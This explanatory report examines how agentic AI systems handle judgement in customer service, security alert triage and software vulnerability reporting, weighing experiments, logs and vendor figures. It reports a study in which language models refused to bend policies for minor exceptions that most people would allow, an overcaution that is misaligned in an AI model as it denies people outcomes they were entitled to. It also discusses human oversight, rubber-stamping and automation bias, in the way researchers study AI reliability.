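# Where agentic AI systems succeed and fail in tasks requiring human judgement

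## What is an agentic system, and what counts as judgement?

An AI agent, or agentic system, is a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and using tools such as searches, databases or commands. Companies now use agents for work that people used to do, such as sorting security alerts, answering customers, interviewing job applicants and writing software from plain-language requests. Much of that work only requires following written rules, which ordinary software has done for decades. The rest takes judgement, which means weighing what matters and deciding on incomplete evidence when written rules do not settle the case.

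The word "agent" has no agreed definition. Computer scientists have used it in different ways since the 1970s, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), which compares the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasises independence from the user. Anthropic defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and picks its own tools. The software developer Willison (2025) attended a conference where several speakers used the word without defining it, until Anthropic's Hannah Moran offered "models using tools in a loop". The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* reserves "agentic AI" for several co-ordinated agents working over long periods, but many writers also use the phrase for a single agent.

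### How the loop works

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives a fuller definition than Moran's phrase. An agentic system receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into smaller tasks, acts by calling tools, observes the results and updates its plan, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or meets a stopping condition. Under this definition, people also check the system much less often than it acts, which matters for every aspect of oversight.

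The model produces text, some of which requests the use of a tool, for instance to look up an order number. A surrounding program runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. The model then runs on the longer input and produces either another request or a final answer. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes tool results as the "ground truth" by which an agent can assess its progress, and recommends limits such as a maximum number of rounds. It also warns that errors can compound. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, and nothing catches a mistake, the whole chain is right only about 60% of the time.

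A chatbot that only answers has no such loop. If someone asks how refunds work, its reply changes nothing outside the conversation. An assistant that only suggests is closer to an agent, since it may look things up and draft a reply, but a person decides whether to send it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, makes the same distinction. With earlier tools, the worker still made the decisions and communicated with the customer, whereas the agent talks to the customer and carries out the service itself.

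Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before each action. An agent's failure can therefore come from the model or from how much autonomy someone chose to give it.

### A late parcel

In an invented example, Ana ordered a £60 coat, which the shop promised for 1 March. On 10 March she writes: "Still no coat, and the party was on Saturday. Please sort this out." The shop gives a full refund for any parcel at least ten days late. The shop's agent may issue refunds of up to £100 without approval, and only to the card the customer used.

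Her message gives the agent its goal. The agent's first plan is to find the order, find the parcel and check the policy. It searches the order database for her email address and finds one order, for one coat. Rules are enough so far, because an ordinary program could match the address and read off the price.

Next the agent calls the courier's tracking service, which has a record of a driver trying to deliver on 5 March and finding nobody in. The agent asks Ana, who replies that she was at home all day. Either the courier's record or her account is wrong, and the agent has no rule for deciding which. Her past orders and the courier's history of doubtful entries might help.

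Her request is unclear too. "Sort this out" might mean her money back, a replacement, or the original coat. The party is over, which points towards a refund, though she may still want the coat. Nine days late is one day short of ten, so the policy, read literally, gives her nothing. The policy's author did not write down whether the shop would want it read literally after a delivery attempt that may never have happened. The reply also depends on her tone, which may be furious or merely brisk.

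The agent could refund the £60 at once, since the sum is under its limit. It could also ask Ana what she wants, or pass the case to a person, which is called an escalation in customer service. Suppose it asks, she chooses the refund, and a supervisor waives the missing day. The agent then goes back to following rules. It calls the payment tool with the amount and the original card, reads the confirmation, writes to Ana and stops.

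### Five kinds of judgement

Ana's short message called for five kinds of judgement, and all of them turn up in other jobs.

Sorting uncertain cases means classifying them when the evidence is mixed, such as deciding whether a claim is honest or a security alert is a real attack. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) divides such decisions into prediction, which estimates how likely each state of the world is, and judgement, used in a narrower sense to mean working out what each outcome is worth. For example, a bank would have no difficulty handling a card payment if it knew whether the payment was fraudulent. Because it doesn't know, it must estimate the likelihood of fraud and weigh the cost of refusing an honest customer against the cost of paying a thief. Their model assumes that only people can do this weighing, but the paper did not test that assumption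 experimentally. An agent that pays or withholds a refund is acting on some weighting of the two costs, whoever supplied it.

Applying a policy to an exception is an old problem in law. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, revisits the 1958 debate in which H.L.A. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but whether it covers a child's scooter is debatable. Lon Fuller replied that a rule's wording could never determine an outcome by itself, even in cases that look clear. If Fuller was right, an agent would still need some judgement however many rules it was given.

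*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) tested this kind of judgement by giving 303 people and 13 language models the same short scenarios. Each scenario had a policy and a reason to bend it, and the study varied how far the case strayed from the policy. In one, a shop accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Most people (72.7%) would process the return, while the models mostly refused. When a friend had set a $10 limit for flour that cost $10.01, 92.3% of people bought it, and the models again tended to refuse. People were also less willing to make an exception when the breach was larger. Most (59.6%) approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius, but 90.6% turned down one that was 15 miles outside. The models' refusal rates hardly changed with distance.

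This result has two limitations. The models all date from 2024 and 2025, and their rigidity was at least partly fixable. After training on just 50 examples of human explanations, OpenAI's models came closer to people's answers, even in scenarios unrelated to the training. The study also measured agreement with people who had no money at stake, and a shop might prefer the strict answer.

Assessing a person's feelings or ability means inferring something that no one can look up. At Alibaba, software checks the agent's chats for signs of customer frustration and transfers the chats where it finds them to a worker. In a job interview, the interviewer has to infer skill from the answers of a candidate who has reason to try to make a good impression.

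Deciding what a vague request means comes up wherever people give instructions in ordinary language, and above all in programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted the reasons why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped of its own accord. Clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13% of the stops, and offering the user a choice between approaches for 35%. (Claude itself did the sorting, so the shares are rough.)

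Deciding whether to act or ask depends on all the other kinds of judgement, because the agent has to consider how sure it should be and how bad a mistake would be. An agent that asks about everything saves little work, but one that never asks will eventually make a mistake it can't undo, such as sending the wrong email to a customer. Feng and colleagues point out that identifying which actions are consequential enough to need approval may itself be hard.

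Human judgement is an inconsistent standard for evaluating agents. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes doctors who give identical patients different diagnoses, and companies where the outcome of a complaint depends on who handles it. An agent that disagrees with one employee may therefore agree with another.

### Counting mistakes

Sorting is the easiest kind of judgement to score, and most scoring uses four measures. Suppose 1,000 customers claim that a parcel never arrived, 50 of them are lying, and an agent flags 80 claims for investigation.

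| | False claim | Honest claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Passed | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are positive, which here means false claims. It is 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, here 40 of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of positive cases that the agent flagged, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The 10 false claims it passed as honest are false negatives.

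Accuracy alone doesn't show most of this. The agent got 950 of the 1,000 claims right, but an agent that never flagged anything would also score 95%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 5 customers in 1,000 were lying, the same agent would catch 4 of them and, with the same false alarm rate, flag about 42 honest people. Its precision would drop to roughly 9% even though its skill had not changed. This is a serious problem for security alerts, because real attacks are rare.

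Deciding which error is worse requires the weighing that Agrawal and colleagues describe. Flagging more claims usually raises recall and lowers precision, but a shop may prefer losing £60 on each lie it misses to insulting honest customers.

Lassiter and Bent explain that tests of how agents use tools also measure the precision and recall of the tool calls. An agent that makes every call a task needs, plus several needless ones, has full recall but poor precision. Customer service also has its own measures. The resolution rate is the share of conversations that solve the customer's problem, and the containment rate is the share that never reach a person, whether or not the problem is solved.

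### Forms of human oversight

Human oversight is any arrangement by which a person can check, correct, stop or take over an agent's work. Engineers were grading such arrangements long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea machines from a distance, and itself adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, in which the user goes from operator, directing everything, to observer, with nothing but an emergency off-switch. In the workplace the main forms are these:

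- Approve every step: the agent proposes each action, and nothing happens until a person agrees.
- Watch and take over: the agent acts by itself while a person follows along and can step in.
- Review the result: the agent finishes the job, and a person checks it before it takes effect.
- Check a sample: people inspect some of the finished cases afterwards.
- Let the agent close the cases it is sure of: only the doubtful ones go to a person.

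Alibaba's workers watch chats and take over, helped by monitoring software because nobody can follow every chat. Claude Code initially asks users to approve each action, but they gradually move away from this. Anthropic found that new users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to actively watching the agent, which is plausible, but the frequency of interruptions doesn't show whether they came at the right moments. Whether any of the five forms reliably catches mistakes is a separate question, and Feng and colleagues list "rubber stamping", or approval without attention, as an open problem.

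### What each kind of evidence can show

A randomised experiment gives the strongest evidence of whether an agent does a job better or worse than the alternative. It assigns people or cases to conditions by chance, so that a difference in outcome can be attributed to the condition. In August 2024 Alibaba assigned 647 customer service workers by employee ID, 302 to supervise the agent alongside their usual chats and 345 to work without it. The two groups should therefore have been alike in skill and patience, apart from chance differences. An experiment doesn't establish how widely its result applies. The agent was eligible for less than 10% of Alibaba's chats, all of them standardised, and customers rated only 17% of the chats in the study.

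Operational records, the logs of agents doing real work, come next. They cover real customers and consequences, often on a very large scale, but users are not randomly assigned. For example, the people who let Claude Code run freely after 750 sessions are also those who liked it enough to keep using it. Logs can also lack important information. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents and could not tell whether the financial trades among them were real.

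A simulation gives an agent made-up cases. Researchers can change one detail precisely, such as moving a price one cent over a limit, while holding everything else constant, which real work does not allow. They can also test many models on the same case. The results show what a model can do, or tends to do, when nothing is at stake.

Vendors' own figures rank lower as evidence because the seller chooses the tasks, the definition of success and when to publish. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it, and it is weak evidence of how the tool would perform for customers with less expert staff. Anthropic's usage logs have some of the same weakness because the company also sells the product.

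Surveys are good evidence of what people believe and what they have bought. The OECD cites a survey in which nearly half of the respondents on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, used agents or planned to, and warns against confusing adoption with maturity. Respondents can report feeling faster, but measuring whether they are requires timing their work against a comparison group.

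The age of the evidence can change this order. The Alibaba experiment is sound evidence about a system from the summer of 2024, but a less rigorous record from 2026 may be a better guide to what a company would get if it bought an agent now.

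## Can agents tell real security threats from false alarms?

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. Software checks records of logins, network traffic and running programs against detection rules and raises an alert when something matches. Alert triage is the first sorting of these alerts into harmless ones, which an analyst closes, and ones worth investigating. On the best evidence so far, agents sort alerts well enough to greatly reduce the number left for analysts, but they still mark some real threats as harmless. People who see an agent's verdict also catch fewer of these threats than people who judge alone.

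Most alerts are harmless because a detection rule can only match activity that looks like an attack, and plenty of ordinary activity does. Attacks are also rare, and the people who write rules have reason to make them sensitive, since a missed intrusion can do far more harm than a few wasted minutes.

### What triage involves

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps in a Security Operations Center* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes a university security operations centre where researchers worked as entry-level analysts to learn the job. Students are the first tier of analysts. A student claims an alert, looks up its addresses and domains, records the findings, and either closes the alert or escalates it to second-tier analysts, who know the network better and can see more of its systems. Students spend much of their time gathering evidence, because each tool holds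 one piece of the answer and they have to move results between tools by hand.

Banstola and colleagues built an agent to do this gathering. It uses gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that people can run on their own machines, because the centre can't let its data leave the network. In one case, the agent investigated an alert about a university computer contacting a server linked to a known backdoor, a program that gives an attacker remote access. The agent pulled the matching network logs and checked the server's domain on VirusTotal, where 17 of 95 security tools flagged it. It then searched three more sets of records to find the internal address, the machine using it and the machine's owner. It concluded that an attacker had probably compromised the machine, and recommended isolating it.

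The agent misjudged another alert, in which a rule had flagged a possible SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a request to a website. It treated the rule match and some poor VirusTotal ratings as strong evidence, classified the alert as malicious, and recommended isolating the machine and blocking the sender. The analyst then told it to look at the traffic itself. The request was for an image whose filename contained "Reverse(1)", which had triggered the rule. The agent changed its verdict to a likely false alarm.

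The first verdict repeated the rule's mistake, which is worrying because the purpose of triage is to check the rule. The prompt printed with the study includes an instruction to inspect the traffic and avoid relying too much on VirusTotal, but Banstola and colleagues don't explain whether they wrote it before or after this case. If they wrote it before, it was not enough to prevent the mistake.

### Microsoft's phishing experiment

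The strongest evidence covers one narrow task, sorting emails that employees report as possible phishing. Phishing emails pose as messages from someone trustworthy to steal passwords or install harmful software. Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and most of the reported emails are harmless. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an agent that Microsoft developed to sort these reports. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The tested version predates the agent's general release, so it is about a year old or more.

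The experiment had 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each sorted a queue of 25 emails into malicious and harmless, one at a time, with no chance to go back. For every email they could open a folder holding a screenshot, the text, the links and cleaned copies of any attachments. Bono assigned the analysts to three groups by chance:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
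- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short reason for it, with the emails it had flagged at the front of the queue.
- The blind group (59) got the same order as the aware group, but without the verdicts and without knowing that an agent had arranged the queue.

The emails were a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them (about 12%) malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because an agent that catches 80% of threats would catch all 11 about one time in twelve. Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples put the agent's precision and recall close to 80%.

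Bono planted errors in the agent's verdicts to study how people respond to them. To make a false negative, Bono took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to harmless, and attached the agent's explanation for a harmless email of the same type. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for instance, got the explanation written for a genuine one. To make a false alarm, Bono did the reverse with a harmless email. Each queue held four malicious emails that the agent had flagged, one planted false alarm, 19 harmless emails that it had passed, and one planted false negative. A fifth of the emails in the queue were therefore malicious, and the agent's precision and recall were both 80%. Bono told the aware group that roughly 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.

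Pay depended on speed and accuracy combined, from $35 for an honest but unremarkable effort to $85 for the top tenth. Correctly identifying a malicious email earned four points and correctly identifying a harmless one earned one, since a missed threat does more harm than a false alarm. Under this scoring, analysts did best by marking as malicious any email with more than a one in five chance of being malicious. This may partly explain why the control group raised so many false alarms.

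In Microsoft's product, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless without an analyst reading them, which Bono calls the "resolve-benign" protocol. In the experiment, however, analysts read all the emails. Bono then calculated what the protocol would have achieved by combining the analysts' answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest. The headline figures are therefore partly reconstructed from measured results.

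| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's precision and recall | Threats found per analyst minute, relative to control | Share of the gain from not reading "harmless" emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

Bono leads with the figure 6.5, which assumes a perfect agent, and calls the last row the pessimistic case. The second row is probably closest to real use because it combines the real base rate with the accuracy Microsoft measured on larger samples.

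Most of the gain comes from reading fewer emails. If 100 reported emails include 12 threats, an analyst without the agent reads all 100 and finds nine or ten. With a perfect agent, the analyst reads only the 12 flagged emails and confirms ten or eleven. That is over nine times as many threats per email read, but 6.5 times as many per minute, because analysts spend longer on each flagged email. If more of the emails are malicious, the analyst can skip fewer of them and the gain shrinks. The blind group also skipped emails but did not see the agent's verdicts and explanations, which account for between 13% and 22% of the gain.

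Threats found per minute is a generous measure, however, because it ignores threats that the agent passes as harmless. Bono's formula divides the number of threats that analysts confirm among the flagged emails by the time they spend on those emails. An agent that flagged only the ten most blatant phishing emails in a thousand would score extremely well.

Bono reports that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, improved by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. Most of the improvement comes from precision, which was 42% in the control group and 100% among analysts who read only the emails the agent flagged. Those analysts could raise a false alarm only by confirming one of the agent's, and the agent raised none on the original emails, so their precision had to be 100%. When the agent's own precision and recall are 80%, the F1 score still rises to 0.77 and precision to 88%, but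 average recall falls from 79% in the control group to 70%. After Bono adjusts for the analysts' experience, the fall is 4 points and not statistically significant, though this doesn't show that no threats are lost.

Bono also finds that the aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group, and takes this as a sign that the agent directed their attention where it mattered. But the published times can't all be in the same unit. The table gives the aware group averages of 2.8 seconds for malicious emails, 1.8 for harmless ones and 50.5 for the full set, and an overall average has to lie between the averages of its parts. The times themselves are therefore unusable, though the 53% may still be right if both groups' times for malicious emails use the same unit, as seems likely.

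### When the agent is wrong

The aware group missed 46% of the planted false negatives, while the control group, which saw the same kind of email with no verdict attached, missed 17% (p = 0.001). A wrong "harmless" verdict made professional analysts almost three times as likely to overlook a phishing email, even though Bono had told them that about one such verdict in twenty was wrong. This is automation bias, the tendency to check less when a machine has already given a verdict.

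The verdicts also reduced false alarms. When the agent correctly judged an email harmless, 86% of the aware group agreed, while 65% of the control group recognised the email as harmless unaided. Since 19 of the 20 "harmless" verdicts in each queue were right, the aware group avoided about four false alarms per queue and missed about 0.3 more threats. That is roughly 14 fewer false alarms for each additional missed threat. Showing analysts these verdicts did more harm than good if a missed phishing email is more than 14 times as harmful as a needless investigation, which seems quite possible.

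Bono instead concludes that if analysts mostly agree with a "harmless" verdict anyway, having them read the email adds little, so the agent may as well close it. That reasoning holds only for analysts who can see the verdict. The control group's results suggest that analysts who can't see it would catch far more of the agent's misses.

Bono found no sign that analysts rubber-stamped the agent's verdicts on flagged emails. The aware group accepted 54% of the planted false alarms, and the control group, working without an agent, wrongly marked 48% of the same kind of email as malicious. But each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so the sample could easily be too small to detect a difference of ten points or more. It's also a little disconcerting that about half the professionals in both groups took a harmless email for an attack.

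The gap between 46% and 17% might be smaller in real use. The agent had originally classified these emails correctly, so they were probably easier to recognise than the ones it gets wrong, and unaided analysts might miss many of those too. But the gap might also be larger, because an agent's own reasons for a wrong verdict would concern the email in front of the analyst and could be more persuasive than reasons borrowed from another message.

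### A thousand reported emails

Suppose that employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and that the agent's precision and recall are both 0.8. The agent flags 96 of the threats and 24 harmless emails, and analysts read those 120 emails. At the aware group's rate of 88%, they confirm about 84 of the 96 threats. Analysts working without the agent read all 1,000 emails and, at the control group's recall of 79%, catch about 95 threats.

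| | By hand | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails read | 1,000 | 120 |
| Threats caught | 95 | 84 |
| Threats missed | 25 | 36 |
| Harmless emails marked malicious | about 300 | 13 |

At a minute per email, the agent reduces reading time from nearly 17 hours to two, but in this example 11 more threats get through. Of the 36 that get through in total, the agent closes 24 without anyone reading them, and analysts wrongly dismiss the other 12 or so. The last row uses the control group's error rate on ordinary harmless emails (35%) and the aware group's rate on planted false alarms (54%).

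The 880 unread emails still contain those 24 threats. The experiment suggests that analysts would find about 13 of them if they could see the agent's verdicts while reading, bringing the total to 97. With the verdicts hidden, they might find about 20, for a total of 104, which is more than people catch by hand. But reading every email would use up nearly all the time the agent saved, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a missed threat does and how much an analyst's hour costs. A quicker option is to read a random tenth of the closed emails with the verdicts hidden. That would find only about two of the 24 threats, but over several weeks a centre could use the results to estimate how many threats its agent was missing.

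### Time saved on eight tickets

Phishing reports are fairly uniform, and each comes with most of its evidence attached. The alerts at the university centre took more investigation, and Banstola and colleagues measured how much time their agent saved on them. Two researchers worked through eight real tickets twice each, once by hand and once with the agent, alternating which came first. Banstola and colleagues report that the agent cut the time by about 40%, but their published times for the individual tickets add up to a reduction of about 36%. The order also made a very large difference.

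| | Total time by hand | Total time with the agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tickets done by hand first | 63 min 34 s | 27 min 45 s | 56% |
| Four tickets done with the agent first | 41 min 34 s | 39 min 56 s | 4% |
| All eight | 105 min 8 s | 67 min 41 s | 36% |

Someone handling a ticket for the second time already knows what it is about, where the evidence is and probably the answer. This exaggerates the agent's time saving when the manual run came first and hides it when the agent's run came first. On ticket 6 the agent's run was slower, at 14 minutes 47 seconds against 10 minutes 21 seconds by hand. Banstola and colleagues explain that someone had to decode a piece of network traffic manually, and that the researcher knew how the second time.

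Alternating the order doesn't remove this effect, but it should roughly balance it across the eight tickets. Another approach is to compare only the first runs, in which a researcher needed about 16 minutes per ticket by hand and 10 minutes with the agent, a saving of 37%. This compares four tickets with four different ones, so one unusually hard ticket could change the result a lot. Still, it is close to the overall figure, and a saving of about a third is a reasonable guess for this agent on these tickets.

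The same result can't be assumed elsewhere. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers who did the timing had built the tool, and they describe the case studies as evidence of feasibility only. They measured speed but don't report how many verdicts were correct with and without the agent. That omission matters because closing alerts a third faster is of little benefit to a centre that also dismisses more real attacks as false alarms.

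### What agreement with analysts measures

Field records cover far more cases, but nobody knows the right answer to a live alert in advance, so companies usually compare the agent's verdict with the analyst's. Elastic, which sells search and security software, does this in its own security centre. Musquez (2026), an automation engineer there, reports in *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* that agreement rose from 60% to 92% with no change of model.

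At 60%, the agent hindered analysts, who found that reading a wrong summary took longer than handling the case themselves and stopped reading the summaries. Elastic then gave its agents more context to use before reaching a verdict: the investigation guide written by the detection rule's author, staff records showing whether the person involved has just joined the company or is about to leave, and the reasons analysts gave for closing cases under the same rule over the previous 30 days. One agent looks for patterns in the old cases, another investigates and reaches a verdict, and a third writes it up for the analyst.

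This fits what Banstola and colleagues saw at the university, where analysts relied on unwritten knowledge. Whether running a hacking tool is suspicious depends on whether the person is a security researcher, and general skill can't supply that fact. The gain from context suggests that much of what looked like bad judgement was a lack of information.

A rule's history can help an agent but can also mislead it. Musquez gives the example of a rule that fired 50 times, 48 of them false alarms. An agent that always answered "false alarm" would be right in 96% of those cases but would miss both real threats. An overall agreement rate of 92% therefore shows little about how well an agent detects real attacks unless it is reported with precision and recall, and Musquez's post gives neither.

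One-click closing may also inflate the figure. Elastic's analysts get the agent's verdict in Slack, a workplace messaging service, with a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct" that fills in the closing notes, tags the case and closes it. Disagreeing takes more effort. Elastic added the button after making the improvements, but Musquez doesn't specify whether the 92% dates from before or after the button. When analysts ignored the agent's summaries, their decisions were a fairly independent check on it. Now they read its verdict first, so even without the button, part of the rise could come from analysts shifting towards its verdicts.

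A rough calculation shows how far agreement could overstate accuracy. If analysts accept 46% of the agent's wrong verdicts, as Microsoft's did with planted false negatives, and never overrule a right one, an agent that is right 85% of the time would show 92% agreement. If the agent's accuracy had stayed at 60% while agreement rose to 92%, analysts would have had to accept 80% of its wrong verdicts, which seems too high. Most of Elastic's improvement is probably real, but the true accuracy could easily be several points lower than reported.

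One mistake can also lead to others. Elastic's prompt instructs the pattern-finding agent to treat analysts' past closing reasons as the truth. If an analyst wrongly accepts a "harmless" verdict in June, that case becomes evidence in July that similar alerts are harmless. Elastic does let analysts mark a verdict as wrong and explain why, and its agents read those notes, but this only corrects errors that somebody notices.

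Stellar Cyber, another seller of security software, reports an even higher agreement rate of 99.7% over 124 days of customer trials covering 138,475 alerts. According to the company's announcement, in Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (2026), the agent closed 64% of those alerts as false alarms, which would be almost 89,000. But Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) gives the number closed as 8,047, or 64% of the verdicts the software issued. That would mean the agent reached a verdict on only about 12,600 alerts, or 9% of the total. The announcement calls the study independent, though its figures come from end-of-trial reports.

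Stellar Cyber's 99.7% agreement rate is suspiciously high. In Microsoft's experiment, unaided professionals matched the expert graders on 82% of the malicious emails that the agent flagged and 65% of the harmless ones that it passed. If Stellar Cyber's analysts had judged independently and with similar accuracy, they would have disagreed with even a perfect agent on far more than 0.3% of alerts. Either the alerts were much easier to judge than Microsoft's emails, or the analysts were mostly following the agent.

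### Letting the agent close cases alone

According to a later post by Musquez, Elastic's security operations centre decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own. The post also reports triage accuracy at each level of the agent's confidence. Letting AI close only the cases it is most confident about is a sensible way to limit the damage from errors, if its more confident verdicts are also more often correct. Testing that requires a reliable record of which verdicts were correct. If that record is again the analysts' closing reasons, it has the same weakness as the 92% figure. High agreement at high confidence could partly reflect analysts trusting confident verdicts more.

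Elastic, a security vendor, uses fixed database queries to close obvious false alarms and sends only the remaining alerts to its agents. It claims that an investigation that took a person 30 minutes now takes an agent under three, but this is the company's own figure and doesn't include the time an analyst needs to check the result.

Elastic is now selling the approach to others. *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the company's AlertZero agents, which offer a choice of three levels of autonomy, depending on the agent. At the most cautious level, an analyst approves every proposed action, such as closing a false alarm or cutting a computer off from the network. At the middle level, agents investigate detection rules and gaps in coverage by themselves but need approval to change anything. At the loosest level, agents take selected actions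 without approval, and analysts review them afterwards. Actions that an analyst approves go on record as the analyst's own decisions. This makes responsibility clear, but it is hard on an analyst who, like Bono's aware group, has read a plausible explanation for a wrong verdict.

There is still little independent evidence from working centres. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran a simulation with 148 analysts, nearly as many as Microsoft had, but on a single vendor's product. Such a simulation can show how people use the product on prepared cases, but not how many attacks it misses in daily use. Banstola and colleagues worked in a real centre and weren't selling anything, but they tested their own tool on only eight tickets. They also cite a system called AACT, which learned from analysts' past decisions which alerts to suppress and cut the workload in a real centre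 by more than 60%. Like Bono's threats per minute, that figure doesn't account for missed attacks, in this case any among the suppressed alerts.

A centre could get that number by planting known attacks in its live queue, as Bono planted errors, and counting how many its agent closes and how many of those its analysts then catch. Neither Elastic's account of the rise to 92% nor Stellar Cyber's figures gives such a count.

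## Can agents judge which software flaws matter?

Other security agents try to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. They read a program's source code, run parts of it, and report suspected flaws to the people who maintain it. By late 2026, most of their reports pointed to real mistakes in the code. Agents are much worse at judging how much a mistake matters, and the people who have to make that judgement can't keep up.

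### Real, serious, worth fixing now

A bug is any mistake in a program, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. Whoever receives a bug report has to decide whether the bug is real, how serious it is, and whether to fix it now.

A test can often show whether a bug is real. If an agent reports that a program crashes when someone enters a name 10,000 characters long, anyone can check by entering one. Security researchers use the term "reproducer" for an input or small program that triggers the problem.

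No such test settles how serious the crash is, because that depends on who can enter a name. In an address book on a private laptop, the owner can only crash her own copy. On a hospital's public login page, a stranger could lock out every patient. The faulty code may be identical in both. Standard severity scores miss this difference because they rate a flaw in theory, as GitLab's *5 ways to fix misleading vulnerability severities with policy* (2026) explains. (GitLab sells a tool for adjusting the scores.)

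Whether to fix a flaw now also depends on what the maintainers would have to put off. Billions of people indirectly use curl, a program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl and leads the project, writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the maintainers brought their October 2026 release forward by a few weeks because of one significant flaw. The release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities. Otherwise, those fixes would presumably have waited for the original date.

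### How many reported flaws are real

The largest record comes from Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The models include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offers only to selected users. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026), the models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws. Six outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and found that 94.2% were real.

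The firms try to reproduce each flaw, so this figure rests on more than their opinion. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* criticized Anthropic early on for not disclosing how often the model flagged sound code, and the dashboard now gives a figure. But Anthropic engages the firms, and it counts a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The firms also don't check a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes the flaws that look most serious.

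Mozilla has rated the severity of flaws that AI agents found in its Firefox browser. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Anthropic reports that Mozilla rated 14 of them high. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs. HEAL Security, a security news site, attributes 271 of them to Mythos Preview, with 180 rated high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A fix is good evidence that the maintainers thought the flaw was real and worth their time. But these figures leave out any reports that Mozilla rejected, so they can't show what share of the agents' reports were correct.

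The curl project has published the rejections too. In October 2026 it joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches open-source projects for security problems. On 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't seem to disclose which model it uses for this, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers assessed all 45 and reached these verdicts:

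- 5 were vulnerabilities.
- 36 were ordinary bugs with no real security risk.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to the security firms' 94.2%. Only 11% identified a vulnerability.

### How serious the flaws are

Anthropic also compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the outside firms, for 1,868 flaws that both had rated.

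| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 56% |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 96% |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 91% |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 79% |

Claude's ratings matched the firms' in 88% of cases, though rating everything high would have matched in 65%. Claude did worst on critical flaws, where ratings matter most. It caught 90% of the flaws the firms rated critical, but the firms agreed with only 56% of its critical ratings. When the two disagreed, Claude gave the higher rating three times out of four. Anthropic attributes the disagreements to each project's own rules, which the firms take into account but Claude can't see when it rates a flaw.

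The 88% is probably still too high. By late May, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real, but rated only 1,094 of those (69%) high or critical and marked down the other 493. The November table covers a longer period but shows only 57 flaws that a firm moved from high or critical to medium or low, so most of the 493 seem to be missing from it. This is probably because the table includes only flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic reports the serious ones first.

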